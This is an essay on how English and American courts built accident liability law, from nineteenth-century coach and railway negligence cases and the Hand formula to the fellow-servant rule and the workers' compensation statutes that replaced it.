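# How common-law courts absorbed railways and motor cars, and what that predicts for AI liability

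## How common-law courts make liability rules

Accident law determines who pays when one person's activity injures another. In England and the United States, judges made most of it by deciding individual disputes. Lawyers call such judge-made law common law, as distinct from the statutes that legislatures pass. Accidents fall mainly under tort, the law of civil wrongs (other than breaches of contract) for which an injured person can sue for damages. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) notes that American tort law is still largely state law, although legislatures increasingly amend by statute the rules that judges first developed.

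When new machines start hurting people, judges have to decide how that law applies to them. English and American judges did this with railways from the 1830s and motor cars from about 1900, and they are now doing it with AI systems. How fast the law responds depends partly on litigants, because judges cannot take up a machine on their own initiative. They must wait until it injures someone and the injured person sues, and they rule only if neither side gives up first.

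### From an injury to a precedent

A lawsuit begins when the injured person (the plaintiff) makes a claim and the other side refuses to pay. In most American injury cases that reach trial, the judge decides what the law requires, and the jury decides what happened and whether the defendant's conduct fell short of that standard. The loser can appeal. Appeal judges decide whether the trial judge got the law right, normally without hearing the witnesses again, and they publish their reasons.

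Lower courts must follow the published reasons of an appeal court in the same system when similar facts come up, and the appeal court itself usually follows them too. Lawyers call this precedent. A jury's verdict sets no precedent, so one jury may find a driver careless and another may excuse a different driver on much the same facts.

One railway accident went through all these stages and led to a ruling on whose precedents count. Tompkins was walking beside the Erie Railroad's tracks in Pennsylvania at night when something that looked like a door, sticking out from a passing freight train, struck him. He sued in a federal court in New York, and the jury awarded him $30,000. The railroad objected that Pennsylvania's judges treated people who walked along the tracks as trespassers, to whom it owed little more than a duty not to injure them deliberately or recklessly. The appeal court upheld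 the award without deciding what Pennsylvania law was. Since 1842, federal judges hearing disputes between citizens of different states had felt free to apply their own view of a "general" common law, and the law in most other states would have supported his claim.

The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938). Justice Louis Brandeis wrote, "There is no federal general common law." A federal judge in such a case must apply the law of the state, whether its legislature or its highest court declared it.

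The United States has some fifty bodies of tort law, and a California ruling does not bind Ohio courts. Ohio judges may still find it persuasive, and much of American tort law has spread this way. England has a single hierarchy of courts, in which a decision by the highest court binds every judge below it. A federal railway ruling from before *Erie* (1938) may rest on "general" law that the courts of the relevant state had never accepted.

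Most claims never produce a ruling. *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare* (Shavell, 2026) puts the share of cases that end without trial at about 90% in American state courts and over 99% in federal courts. These figures overstate settlement because they include cases that plaintiffs drop or judges dismiss or transfer, but they also leave out the many claims that people settle before filing suit.

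In Shavell's example of why people settle, a court would award the victim $100,000, and a trial would cost the victim $60,000 and the injurer $65,000. The victim would come away from trial with $40,000 and the injurer would be out $165,000, so both do better by settling for any amount in between. A settlement also leaves no precedent, because no judge decides the case. (A case can make law without a trial if a judge dismisses it and the plaintiff appeals.) A company that expects many similar claims therefore has a further reason to settle the ones it might lose, so the accidents that lead to published rulings may be unrepresentative.

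When judges do have to rule on something new, they seldom reason from scratch. Sharkey (2023), discussing a book by the tort scholars Kenneth Abraham and G. Edward White, highlights their observation that outside pressure for change is "almost always filtered through received doctrinal frameworks." In practice, judges look for the older thing that the new machine most resembles, and their choice can greatly affect the outcome.

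### One accident under three kinds of liability

Courts most often apply negligence, which makes a defendant liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. The plaintiff must prove every element.

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care. A judge normally decides this.
- **Breach.** The defendant did not take that care.
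- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was the sort of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen.
- **Damage.** The plaintiff suffered a loss that the law recognises.

According to a legal report on driverless vehicles from the National Academies Press, the parties in ordinary car accident cases argue about breach, causation and how much of the loss was the plaintiff's own fault, and rarely about duty.

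Suppose a van's brakes fail and it hits a pedestrian. Her medical bills and lost wages come to $40,000, and a court would value her pain and lasting disability at another $60,000. A dashboard light had been on for four days, indicating that the brakes needed service. CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, a chapter of a law-school casebook, uses the example of the warning light to show how much can depend on the details. Four days may be a short delay for a new vehicle that has never had problems, but rather a long one for an old vehicle that has. The driver may also have already booked the first appointment that work allowed.

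Under negligence, the pedestrian recovers $100,000 if the jury thinks that the driver waited too long and that a garage would have found the fault. If the jury thinks the driver behaved reasonably, she recovers nothing, however badly the van hurt her. American judges of the late nineteenth century openly accepted that result. According to *The Emergence and Doctrinal Development of Tort Law, 1870–1930* (White, 2014), they left injured people to bear their own losses unless someone could show negligence, because they thought industrial enterprise was worth encouraging. The pedestrian may also have no way to find out about the light. Judges partly addressed this problem with res ipsa loquitur, the rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened.

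Now suppose that the owner of a van is strictly liable for the harm it does. The injured woman recovers the full $100,000 without any argument about the light, but she still has to prove that the van caused her injuries. If she sues the manufacturer under modern product law, she likewise need not show that the company was careless, but she must show that the van was defective when the company sold it and that the defect caused the crash. If she alleges a design defect, meaning that the intended design is itself dangerous, the argument can closely resemble one about negligence.

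The third possibility is no-fault compensation. An insurer or a public fund pays her quickly, without asking who was careless, but pays only a limited sum, perhaps the $40,000 with nothing for pain. Judges can move the law between negligence and strict liability by themselves, but no-fault schemes have to come from legislatures because judges cannot set up a fund or fix a scale of benefits. In *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, Gifford (2018) treats these three as the options open to a society with a dangerous new technology. He argues that the choice depends on how often the technology injures people, how badly it injures them, how hard fault is to prove, and how useful people think the technology is.

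### What counts as reasonable care

A rule fixes in advance what people must do, while a standard such as "reasonable care" leaves a judge or jury to decide afterwards whether the conduct was good enough. The best-known attempt to spell out what reasonable care involves came from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, in a case about a sunken barge.

In January 1944 men from a tug in New York harbour adjusted the lines of a row of barges, which then broke adrift. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody told them it was leaking, because the man who looked after the barge had gone ashore the evening before and had been away for 21 hours. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, had to decide whether his absence counted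 as carelessness by the barge's owner, which would reduce what the owner could recover.

He went back through about a century of decisions on absent bargees and found no general rule in them. His own court had faulted a boat whose bargee went ashore for breakfast, yet in another case it had excused a barge whose man was away from nine in the morning until half past one. The reason, he thought, was that an owner's duty depends on three quantities which change with the time and place: the probability P that the vessel will break away, the loss L if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

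B < P × L.

Hand put no figures into the formula. He reasoned that the harbour was crowded and busy with wartime traffic, that the January days were short, and that someone in a hurry might well handle the lines badly. The owner should therefore have had a man aboard during daylight working hours, and because it had not, it recovered only two thirds of the loss from the sinking. The ruling was narrow, as precedents often are, and Hand expressly left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night. It was also an admiralty ruling, and admiralty is a field in which federal judges do make law, so no state court had to follow it.

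Suppose a haulage firm can buy a sensor that stops a truck from reversing into people. Without it, there is a 1% chance over the truck's working life of an accident that costs $1 million. The sensor removes that risk, so P × L is 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. If the sensor costs $15,000, the firm is not negligent if it leaves the sensor off, even towards a person the truck later hits. If the price falls to $8,000 a few years later, a firm that still leaves it off is negligent. The lower price changes the result even though nobody has overruled a case or passed a statute, and the judge still tells the jury to decide whether the firm took "reasonable care."

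The result also depends on the danger. If the truck operates in a crowded yard, where the chance of an accident is 2%, P × L becomes $20,000, and even the $15,000 sensor is worth its cost. But if the sensor prevents only half the accidents in the original yard, it saves $5,000, and the firm need not pay $8,000 for it. This last calculation, which compares a precaution's cost with the harm it prevents, is closer to how economists now use the formula. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that the test Hand applied was somewhat different from the one later theorists named after him.

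A fixed rule would not adjust to the price of sensors. A rule requiring one on every truck when they cost $15,000 would have made firms spend $5,000 more per truck than the accidents were expected to cost. If the state's highest court had instead held at that price that truck owners never have to fit a sensor, the precedent would have continued to protect owners when the price fell to $8,000, and even to $800, until that court overruled it or the legislature changed the law.

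Rules still have advantages. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) points out that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the court that judges them later. If the sensor costs $9,500 and engineers can say only that the risk is between 0.5% and 1.5%, P × L is anywhere from $5,000 to $15,000, and the firm cannot know whether it is obeying the law until a jury decides. Such estimates are least reliable for new machines. A standard can therefore adapt to a new machine in principle, but the people who build and use the machine can wait years to learn what the standard requires of them.

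### Three measures of delay

How long courts take to make a liability rule depends on what one counts. The shortest interval, the time to the first ruling, runs from the machine's entry into ordinary public use to the first reported decision on who must pay for an injury it caused. The first injuries happen before that decision, sometimes long before. *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles* (Graham 2012), a study of how tort law absorbed cars, aeroplanes, broadcasting and Tasers, gives some reasons for the delay. Early adopters tend to have claims that are harder to identify and to win, and injured people and their lawyers may hold back because they do not know whether a court would recognise the claim. The National Academies report predicts the same lag with driverless vehicles, and adds that the first few decisions may have more influence than they deserve because there will be so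 few of them.

A first ruling may not last. The earliest published American decision in a tort suit over a motor car, according to the same report, dates from 1900, and a higher court reversed it in 1901. The time to a settled rule therefore runs from the same starting point to the decision that later courts in that state or country treat as settling the question. Historians can usually identify that decision only in hindsight, and they may disagree about which it was.

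The time to general adoption comes last. In the United States, a rule reaches that point once most states have accepted it. In England, a decision of the highest court settles a rule and makes it general on the same day. American states take longer, and their courts look to one another's decisions. Canon and Baum's *Patterns of Adoption of Tort Law Innovations* (1981) followed 23 new tort doctrines through the state courts from 1876 to 1975. Bird and Smythe's *Legal Precedents, Judicial Discretion, and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability Rule* examined the adoption of strict liability for manufacturing defects between 1962 and 1987. It found that states mostly followed others in the same federal judicial region, and that this influence outweighed economic and political differences between them.

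*Stable Divisions of Authority* (Abraham 2009) shows that the states often converge on a rule after several decades, but it also describes doctrines on which they never have. In 1980 California's highest court heard a case about the drug DES, which had injured daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. The daughters usually could not tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. A number of states adopted the rule. By the time the question reached other states later in the decade, an insurance crisis and a more conservative bench had made judges wary of extending liability, and many courts rejected it. Nearly thirty years after the California decision, Abraham found that neither group of states had changed its position or showed any sign of doing so.

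## Railways and the rise of negligence, 1830–1880

When the first passenger railways opened around 1830, English law had no general rule that careless people must pay for the harm they do. It had forms of action, which were standard types of claim, each with its own writ and requirements. An accident victim normally had to choose between two of them. Trespass covered direct injuries, and "trespass on the case" (Case) covered indirect ones. Someone hit by a log thrown into the road would sue in Trespass, while someone who tripped over it an hour later would sue in Case. The American states kept the same forms after independence.

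A plaintiff who chose the wrong form of action lost the suit and had to start again. The choice also affected what the plaintiff had to prove. From the seventeenth century, a plaintiff who sued in Case over an accident had to show negligence. In Trespass, on the traditional view, the plaintiff had to show only that the defendant's own act had directly caused the injury. An English law report of 1466 gives the example of a man who raises a stick to defend himself and hurts somebody behind him. He has to pay for the injury even though he was entitled to raise the stick and did not mean to hurt the bystander.

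### Coach collisions before the railways

Better roads and carriages raised coach speeds from 4 or 5 miles an hour in 1750 to between 10 and 14 in 1830. By the mid-1830s there were about fifteen times as many road passengers as forty years earlier. Collisions became more common, and lawyers called the lawsuits that followed "running-down cases".

Gifford takes *Leame v. Bray* (1803) as typical of the accidents of the time. The defendant drove his carriage into the plaintiff's. The plaintiff's driver fell to the ground, the horses bolted, and the plaintiff broke his collarbone jumping clear. The defendant argued that the plaintiff should have sued in Case because the injury came from the jump and was therefore indirect. The judges allowed the claim in Trespass because the defendant's use of force had set off everything that followed.

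That ruling made it difficult for later plaintiffs to choose the right form of action. Most coachmen had too little money to be worth suing, so an injured person wanted to sue the coach's owner under vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong. Judges recognised vicarious liability only in Case. But if it emerged at trial that the owner had been driving, the injury was direct, the proper form was Trespass, and a plaintiff who had sued in Case lost.

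In *Williams v. Holland* (1833) the judges solved the problem by letting plaintiffs sue in Case even for a direct injury, so long as the defendant had inflicted it carelessly, not deliberately. A lawyer who chose Case was now safe whoever had been driving, but had to prove carelessness. English judges had made carelessness the usual test for road accidents before the country had much of a railway network. Parliament let plaintiffs combine the two forms in a single writ in 1852 and abolished them in 1875. New York introduced a single form of civil action in 1848, but Michigan did not complete the same change until 1915.

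### *Brown v. Kendall* and *Readhead v. Midland Railway*

The leading American statement of the negligence rule came from a Massachusetts case about a dogfight. Kendall tried to separate two fighting dogs with a stick. As he stepped back, he raised the stick over his shoulder and hit Brown, who was standing behind him, in the eye. The facts almost exactly matched the example from 1466, and Brown sued in Trespass.

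In *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts's highest court ruled that Brown could recover for a direct blow only if he proved that Kendall either meant to hit him or was at fault. If Kendall had used ordinary care, meaning the care that prudent people would use when facing that danger, Brown had to bear the loss himself.

American casebooks commonly present the decision as the arrival of a general negligence standard. Abraham and White, in *The Transformation of the Civil Trial*, think this reads too much into the decision. They point out that Shaw wrote "in fault", not "at fault". In their view, he meant something close to what pleaders called neglect, a failure to perform an obligation the law already imposed, and the broad modern duty to act reasonably in all the circumstances came later.

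English railway passengers had a contract with the company, so their claims depended on what the company had promised. Readhead was travelling on the Midland Railway when the metal tyre of a wheel broke and his carriage overturned. The tyre had a manufacturing flaw that no inspection would have found. He argued that the company had guaranteed him a carriage fit for the journey. The appeal judges held in *Readhead v. Midland Railway* (1869) that the company had promised only reasonable care. They thought it unjust to read into the contract a promise that no company could be sure of keeping.

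Carriers of goods were under a much stricter rule and normally had to pay for what they lost or damaged even if they had been careful. A merchant whose crate was destroyed on the same train could therefore have recovered its value, while Readhead recovered nothing for his injuries. The ruling came 39 years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, but companies and passengers probably had little doubt about the law in the meantime, because judges already applied the same rule to stagecoach passengers.

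People injured by trains at crossings or beside the line had no contract with the company. They too generally had to prove negligence, although landowners whose crops caught fire from engine sparks had some success arguing for strict liability.

### Why claims lagged behind injuries

Between 1872 and 1875, accidents on British railways killed about 1,300 people a year and injured more than 4,000. Over half of them were railway employees, and judges had barred most claims by workers against their employers. Passengers, however, sued in large numbers. One English judge of the period remarked that no kind of lawsuit had recently been more common.

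Lawsuits came more slowly in America. Abraham Lincoln practised law in Springfield, Illinois, from 1836 to 1861, and the surviving records of his practice include 21 negligence cases, 13 about damage to property and eight about bodily injury. Studies of city courts date the great increase in injury suits to between 1880 and about 1910. According to Abraham and White, the increase began one to two decades after railways and streetcars had become the main form of urban transport.

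They attribute much of the delay to a rule of evidence. From about 1600, neither the parties to an ordinary civil trial nor anyone else with a financial interest in the result could testify, because lawyers feared they would lie under oath. If a train hit a woman at a quiet crossing, she could not tell the jury that she had looked both ways and that the driver had not blown the whistle. Unless a disinterested bystander had been watching, she might have no evidence to offer.

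An engine driver counted as an interested witness, because a railway that had to pay damages could in principle recover them from the employee at fault. In many states, however, he could testify if the railway released him from that liability. The jury in such a trial heard a first-hand account from the railway's side and nothing comparable from the victim's.

Connecticut was the first state to repeal the bar in civil cases, in 1848. Parliament repealed it for England in 1851. Nine more American states followed in the 1850s, eighteen in the 1860s and three in the 1870s.

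A railway case that reached the highest court of Massachusetts in 1864, seven years after the state's repeal, illustrates what juries had been missing. The plaintiff testified that he had crossed the station platform at a slight angle, looking for the place to board. He saw the train from Boston only as he stepped off the platform, when it was twenty or thirty feet away, and heard its whistle an instant later. He also admitted that he could have seen a train at least 150 yards off from the outer edge of the platform, and that he did not remember looking that way until he was stepping onto the track. Abraham and White found no plaintiff's testimony this detailed in the pre-repeal opinions they read. It could help either side, because a jury could use it to decide whether the railway had been careless and whether the plaintiff had been careless himself.

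Plaintiffs could now describe their pain as well. In 1853 Connecticut's highest court heard the claim of a man who had fallen with his wagon from a bridge onto the rocks below. It approved an instruction that let the jury consider the danger he had been in, reasoning that injury to a person includes mental suffering. A leading American treatise on negligence covered damages for pain in half a sentence in its first edition (1869) and in a separate section citing more than a dozen cases in its fourth (1888).

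It is harder to establish how far repeal caused the surge in claims. Abraham and White call their hypotheses "suggestive rather than capable of proof", mainly because few records of testimony survive. Among reported decisions that mentioned negligence, they found the phrase "the plaintiff testified" in 13 from the 1850s and 264 from the 1870s. The increase is good evidence that plaintiffs used their new right but weak evidence that more people sued, since the phrase could hardly have appeared while the bar was in force.

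The few local studies of court filings provide little support for the theory. In St. Louis, tort suits did not increase noticeably until after 1910, more than four decades after the repeal of 1866. In Chippewa County, Wisconsin, suits over deliberate damage to land rose from 3 in the decade before repeal to 15 in the decade after, but no other kind of suit increased. Many such comparisons are unreliable because the Civil War took a large part of the male population away from home.

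Connecticut had let plaintiffs testify for more than thirty years when the national surge began, so repeal alone cannot explain the timing. It probably removed one barrier to many claims, but other obstacles continued to hold them back.

In the early nineteenth century, American judges usually refused to allow contingent fees, under which a lawyer takes a share of any damages and charges nothing if the case fails. They regarded the arrangement as champerty, an unlawful trade in other people's lawsuits. According to Gifford, judges and legislatures in most states had dropped the prohibition by the middle of the century, so an injured labourer with no savings could hire a lawyer.

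A person injured by a railway could also sue a defendant with money. In a farming economy, the person who caused an accident was often a relative or neighbour who had little money and would remain part of the victim's life. The railway lines linking the eastern states with the Midwest in the 1850s had capital of $17 million to $35 million each, and few people felt awkward about making a claim against them. Gifford adds that contingent fees brought more claims, but that the growing number of badly injured people with wealthy potential defendants also made injury work attractive to lawyers. White cites the growth of cities as another reason claims kept rising into the twentieth century.

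### Why negligence became the rule

In 1871 the future Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reviewed a textbook on torts and, as White recounts, doubted that torts was a proper subject for a law book. He saw it as a collection of leftover claims. Ten years later, in *The Common Law*, he stated as a general principle that "loss from accident must lie where it falls", unless someone had caused it intentionally or negligently. Historians have disagreed since the 1970s about why American judges adopted that principle.

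Morton Horwitz argued in *The Transformation of American Law* (1977) that the law of 1800 had generally favoured compensation, whether or not the defendant was at fault. On his account, judges replaced this with negligence in the decades before the Civil War and so subsidised growing industries. Railways did not have to pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented, and farmers, workers and other people with little power bore those costs instead. Lawrence Friedman had made a similar argument in *A History of American Law* (1973), that judges framed rules to suit young businesses, or at least rules they thought would suit them.

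*Brown v. Kendall* fits this view poorly. The legal scholar Charles Gregory suggested in 1951 that Shaw wanted to protect new industries from expensive claims, though he admitted that this was "pure speculation". As Abraham and White point out, Shaw does not mention industry or dangerous enterprise anywhere in his opinion. The English running-down cases also fit poorly, because plaintiffs there chose the action of Case to reach wealthier defendants, even though it required them to prove carelessness.

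It is also unclear whether the older law was as strict as Horwitz supposed. In *Weaver v. Ward* (1616) a soldier's musket went off during an exercise and wounded another soldier. The judges held him liable but said that he would have had a defence if he had been "utterly without fault". The exception was narrow and the defendant had to prove it, but it shows that judges were considering fault two centuries before the railways. Horwitz explains early cases that mention negligence by arguing that judges before the 1830s used the word for the breach of a specific duty, such as one under a contract or a statute. Abraham and White's reading of Shaw's "in fault" gives him some support on this point, though they reject the story about Shaw's motives.

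A more basic objection is that the law before negligence was, in practice, closer to no liability than to strict liability. Robert Rabin made a version of this argument in 1981. A right to damages without proof of fault is worth little to someone who cannot testify, cannot pay a lawyer and was hurt by a relative with no money. Gifford, who thinks the formal standard was strict, agrees that businesses paid very little under it. If the right comparison is with the law in practice, victims were better off in 1880 than in 1800, and the change is hard to describe as a subsidy at their expense. Horwitz could reply that victims would have done better still if judges had kept strict liability and the practical obstacles had fallen anyway.

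For a 1981 article, Gary Schwartz read the nineteenth-century tort decisions of the appeal courts in New Hampshire and California to see how judges had treated industrial defendants. He concluded that negligence had grown out of older law more gradually than Horwitz allowed, and that judges had often been demanding towards railways and sympathetic to victims. Part of his evidence was that judges in both states usually let the jury decide whether a plaintiff had been contributorily negligent. Under the rule of contributory negligence, plaintiffs recovered nothing if their own carelessness had helped to cause the accident, and critics had seen the rule as a way to take cases away from juries that favoured plaintiffs.

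In Massachusetts and Maine, by contrast, plaintiffs had to prove that they had been careful themselves, and Abraham and White found cases there in which judges, rather than juries, ruled that the plaintiff had failed to prove it. They relied on only a handful of decisions, but Schwartz's two states are also a small base for a claim about the whole country. In 1989 Schwartz conceded that negligence had become a formal legal category by the middle of the century, which it had not been in 1800, and said he was now inclined to avoid sweeping statements about whether the change was new or evolutionary. *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz*, a later review of his work, concludes that he read the record mostly correctly, but that the fault principle was less robust throughout the century than he suggested.

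Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law, explained negligence by its efficiency rather than by sympathy or subsidy. In *A Theory of Negligence* (1972) he examined 1,528 American appeal decisions in accident cases from 1875 to 1905. He argued that judges had in effect been applying the test that Learned Hand later wrote down as a formula, which encouraged people to take the precautions that were worth their cost and no others.

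His sample is much larger than anyone else's, but it starts 25 years after *Brown v. Kendall*, so it can show how judges applied negligence but not why they adopted it. There is also a theoretical difficulty, because strict liability can give firms the same incentive to take care. A haulage firm that can avoid $10,000 in expected accident costs with an $8,000 sensor will buy it under negligence, but it will also buy it under strict liability, because it would otherwise expect to pay more than $8,000 in damages. Showing that efficiency favoured negligence in particular requires considering other factors, such as the care that victims take or the cost of running the courts.

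Gifford attributes the rise of negligence to the technology itself. Machines made injuries more common and also much worse, since a locomotive hits a person with far more force than a horse or a handcart. If judges had kept applying strict liability, railways and factories would have owed enormous sums in damages, and most Americans thought these enterprises too valuable to burden in that way. This is close to Friedman's account of what judges wanted, but Gifford stresses the injuries themselves and puts much less weight on which social class ended up paying for them. He accepts that the bar on testimony delayed the change, but thinks the number of injuries would eventually have changed the law anyway.

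The dates are a problem for this explanation, as they are for Horwitz's. When Shaw decided *Brown v. Kendall*, the United States had about 9,000 miles of railway, compared with 30,000 ten years later. His court had written opinions in only ten tort appeals in 1849, and the great increase in injury suits was still thirty years away. Judges may have foreseen the cost of those suits, and Massachusetts had more track than most states, but nothing in Shaw's opinion suggests that he did. The English judges who decided *Williams v. Holland* were dealing with horse-drawn traffic and confusion over pleading. On this evidence, the idea that liability should depend on carelessness was already well established when the railway claims arrived. The railways added a very large number of cases in which judges and juries had to work out what careful behaviour required.

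## Injured workers: a rule courts made and legislatures removed, 1837–1948

If a switchman's carelessness derailed a nineteenth-century train, an injured passenger could usually recover damages from the railway, but an injured engine driver could not. Judges had made an exception to vicarious liability for injuries that one employee caused another, known as the fellow-servant rule in America and common employment in England. The exception took shape in the first two decades of the railways. English judges never overturned it, and Parliament abolished it in 1948.

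### The butcher's van

Lawyers usually trace the rule to a case about a butcher's wagon, not a railway. On 30 May 1835 Thomas Fowler, a butcher in Market Deeping, sent his servant Charles Priestley out with a wagonload of mutton. *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort of Negligence* (Stein 2003) reconstructs the journey from local newspapers. Four horses could not move the load, and the driver told Fowler he ought to be ashamed of sending it out. Fowler called him a damned fool, and some of Fowler's other employees got the wagon moving. Near Peterborough, Priestley and the driver heard a crack. An innkeeper inspected the wagon by lantern light and found nothing wrong, but soon afterwards the front axle broke. About four hundredweight of mutton (200 kg) fell on Priestley and broke his thigh. He spent nineteen weeks at the inn, and his care cost £50.

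A jury awarded Priestley £100. Fowler's lawyers then asked the Court of Exchequer to rule that a servant had no such claim in law. Nobody could point to an earlier case in which a servant had sued a master over an injury at work, so the judges felt free to consider what would follow if they allowed one. In *Priestley v Fowler* (1837), Lord Abinger warned that liability would "carry us to an alarming extent". He said a footman could then sue his master because the coachman was drunk, or because the chambermaid had put the footman in a damp bed.

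Abinger also thought that Priestley must have known at least as well as Fowler whether the van was overloaded, and that he could have refused to go. He argued that servants would be less careful to guard against their co-workers' negligence if they could recover damages. The judges cancelled the award.

Stein argues that later lawyers misread this decision. Priestley had complained of an overloaded and defective van, and he never alleged that a fellow employee had been careless. Stein dates the English rule from *Hutchinson v. York, Newcastle and Berwick Railway* (1850), in which the same court rejected a claim by the widow of a railway labourer killed when two of the company's trains collided. The judges said that they could not distinguish her case in principle from Priestley's, and that workers accept the risk of their colleagues' negligence when they take the job. Stein is probably right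 about what the 1837 judges had to decide. But Abinger's drunken coachman was a fellow servant, so the 1837 decision gave the judges of 1850 some support. By then a Massachusetts court had applied the same idea to a railway.

### Farwell's hand

Nicholas Farwell drove engines for the Boston and Worcester Rail Road at $2 a day, which was more than he had earned as a machinist. On 30 October 1837 his train ran off the track at a switch that another employee, Whitcomb, had allegedly left in the wrong position. A wheel destroyed Farwell's right hand. The railroad denied that Whitcomb was at fault but assumed he was for the sake of argument, so that the judges could rule on the law.

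Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw ruled for the railroad in *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842). He reasoned that vicarious liability protects strangers, whereas an employee has a contract with the employer that determines who bears which risks. Farwell's contract did not mention accidents, so Shaw presumed that people who take a job accept its ordinary dangers, including careless colleagues, and that their wages include something for the risk. He also thought the rule would make the work safer, because employees could watch one another, report carelessness and leave if the employer did nothing.

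This reasoning fits Priestley's accident fairly well. Priestley was there when the driver complained about the load, and he rode on the van anyway. Farwell, however, could not supervise a switchman from a moving engine. He also had nothing to report, since both sides agreed that Whitcomb was generally careful and trustworthy and that Farwell knew it.

Farwell's lawyers argued that the rule should not apply to employees in different departments who worked far apart. Shaw replied that nobody could draw that line in practice. Two men at separate fires in a blacksmith's shop may work independently a few feet apart, while men making the same rope may be hundreds of feet apart and out of sight of each other. In any case, he said, the employer's exemption rested on the contract, not on the worker's ability to protect himself.

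That answer kept the rule consistent but gave up much of the argument about safety. Shaw even suggested that Farwell might have had a claim if one company had owned the track and another the trains, because he and Whitcomb would then have had different employers. Yet that arrangement would not have made the switch any less dangerous or any easier for Farwell to check.

The argument about wages was stronger, since dangerous jobs did tend to pay somewhat more. But the economic historian Fishback notes that workers had few opportunities to buy accident insurance with the extra money. Most relied on savings, which an accident early in a working life could quickly exhaust.

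### Three defences to one claim

Employers had two other defences. Contributory negligence defeated claims by careless workers, as it did claims by careless passengers and pedestrians. Under assumption of risk, an employer was not liable for dangers that were normal for the job, or for unusual ones that the worker knew about and accepted.

Suppose that Farwell's switch had no signal to show which way it was set, that he had known this for months, and that he approached it too fast to stop. If he blames Whitcomb, the fellow-servant rule defeats him. If he blames the railroad itself for not putting up a signal, he meets assumption of risk, because he knew about the danger and kept working. If he finds a way round both, his speed is contributory negligence and he still recovers nothing. (The real railroad did allege that Farwell had been negligent, but the case ended before a jury could consider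 it.)

Judges later softened these rules without abandoning them. Shaw had left open whether an employer would be liable for a defective engine, and American courts came to hold that employers themselves had a duty to hire suitable workers, provide safe equipment and a safe workplace, and warn of dangers. English judges let workers sue employers for breaking safety statutes, although they seldom allowed suits for breach of statute in other fields.

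Washington State's highest court went further. According to *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000), it ruled in 1902 that employers who broke the law by leaving a machine unguarded could not plead assumption of risk. Employers then persuaded the legislature to require only "reasonable" safeguards, but in 1905 the court interpreted this to mean every safeguard necessary to prevent accidents. The court heard six employers' liability cases in 1904 and 35 in 1905.

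### What injured workers received

Most claims never reached a judge. The New York Commission on Employers' Liability studied 994 temporary injuries and found that only 110 of the workers got anything by making a formal legal claim. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) combined studies of workplace deaths from several states, mostly from around 1910. About 43% of the families had received nothing from the employer, and the average payment across all the families was a little over half a year's earnings.

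Some of these families would have lost under any law that depended on fault. Crystal Eastman investigated 526 deaths at work in the Pittsburgh area in 1906 and 1907. In *Work Accidents and Employers’ Liability*, a 1910 speech to the National Conference of Charities and Correction, she estimated that nobody was to blame in about 30% of the cases, the dead man or his fellow workers in 30%, the employer or a supervisor in 30%, and both sides in 10%. She concluded that some accidents were inevitable in industry, but that the law still treated the typical case as "one man's carelessly hitting another with his hoe". Within a year of the deaths, 53 of the 132 widows for whom she had figures had gone out to work.

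Lawyers took part of what employers paid. In a Minnesota sample of 45 deaths, legal expenses took 11.9% of all the compensation. Only eight families had any legal expenses, and they gave up about 30% of their compensation. Some of what employers spent on insurance also never reached families. For most of the decade after 1900, liability insurers in Washington State paid out less than half of what they collected in premiums.

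The ratio of legal costs to compensation was even higher in an English case from 1840. A factory owner conceded £100 to Elizabeth Cottrell, whose dress had caught on an unfenced shaft. He also paid legal costs of £600 according to Stein, or £500 according to another account. Cottrell could sue because a philanthropist, Lord Ashley, sponsored her claim.

### Legislatures step in

British miners' unions challenged common employment in the courts in the mid-nineteenth century and lost. They had more success in Parliament after 1867, when many more working men gained the vote. The Employers' Liability Act 1880 made employers liable for the negligence of supervisors and, on railways, of the people in charge of signals, points and trains. An English driver in Farwell's position could now sue. But the rule still applied to most other accidents, and the worker still had to prove that somebody had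 been careless.

American legislatures began with similar reforms. In 1900, seven states had laws limiting the defences of employers outside the railways, and by 1911, 23 did. New York passed such a law in 1902, but a series of court rulings negated most of it within about a year. Congress removed the fellow-servant rule for interstate railway workers in the Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908. Under the Act, a worker's own carelessness reduces the damages but does not defeat the claim.

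Parliament had already gone further with the Workmen's Compensation Act 1897, which made employers in railways, mines, factories and some other dangerous industries pay for accidents at work whether or not anyone was at fault. Only serious and wilful misconduct by the worker could bar a claim. Payments were half the worker's previous earnings, up to £1 a week. Parliament extended the scheme to other occupations in 1906.

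Forty-three American states passed workers' compensation laws between 1911 and 1921. Under these laws, workers gave up the right to sue for negligence in exchange for a limited but nearly certain payment. In most states a commission, rather than a court, administered the claims.

Under New Jersey's 1911 law, for example, the family of a worker who died received 45% of his wage for up to 300 weeks, with a minimum of $5 and a maximum of $10 a week, plus $100 for the funeral. On the average national wage of $14.83, that came to $6.67 a week for nearly six years. Discounted at 5%, the payments were worth $1,840 at the outset, or about two and a half years' earnings. Under the old law, a family that proved negligence and overcame all three defences could have recovered much more, but Fishback and Kantor estimate that only about 3% of the bereaved families in their Illinois and Pennsylvania samples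 did better than they would have under the new law.

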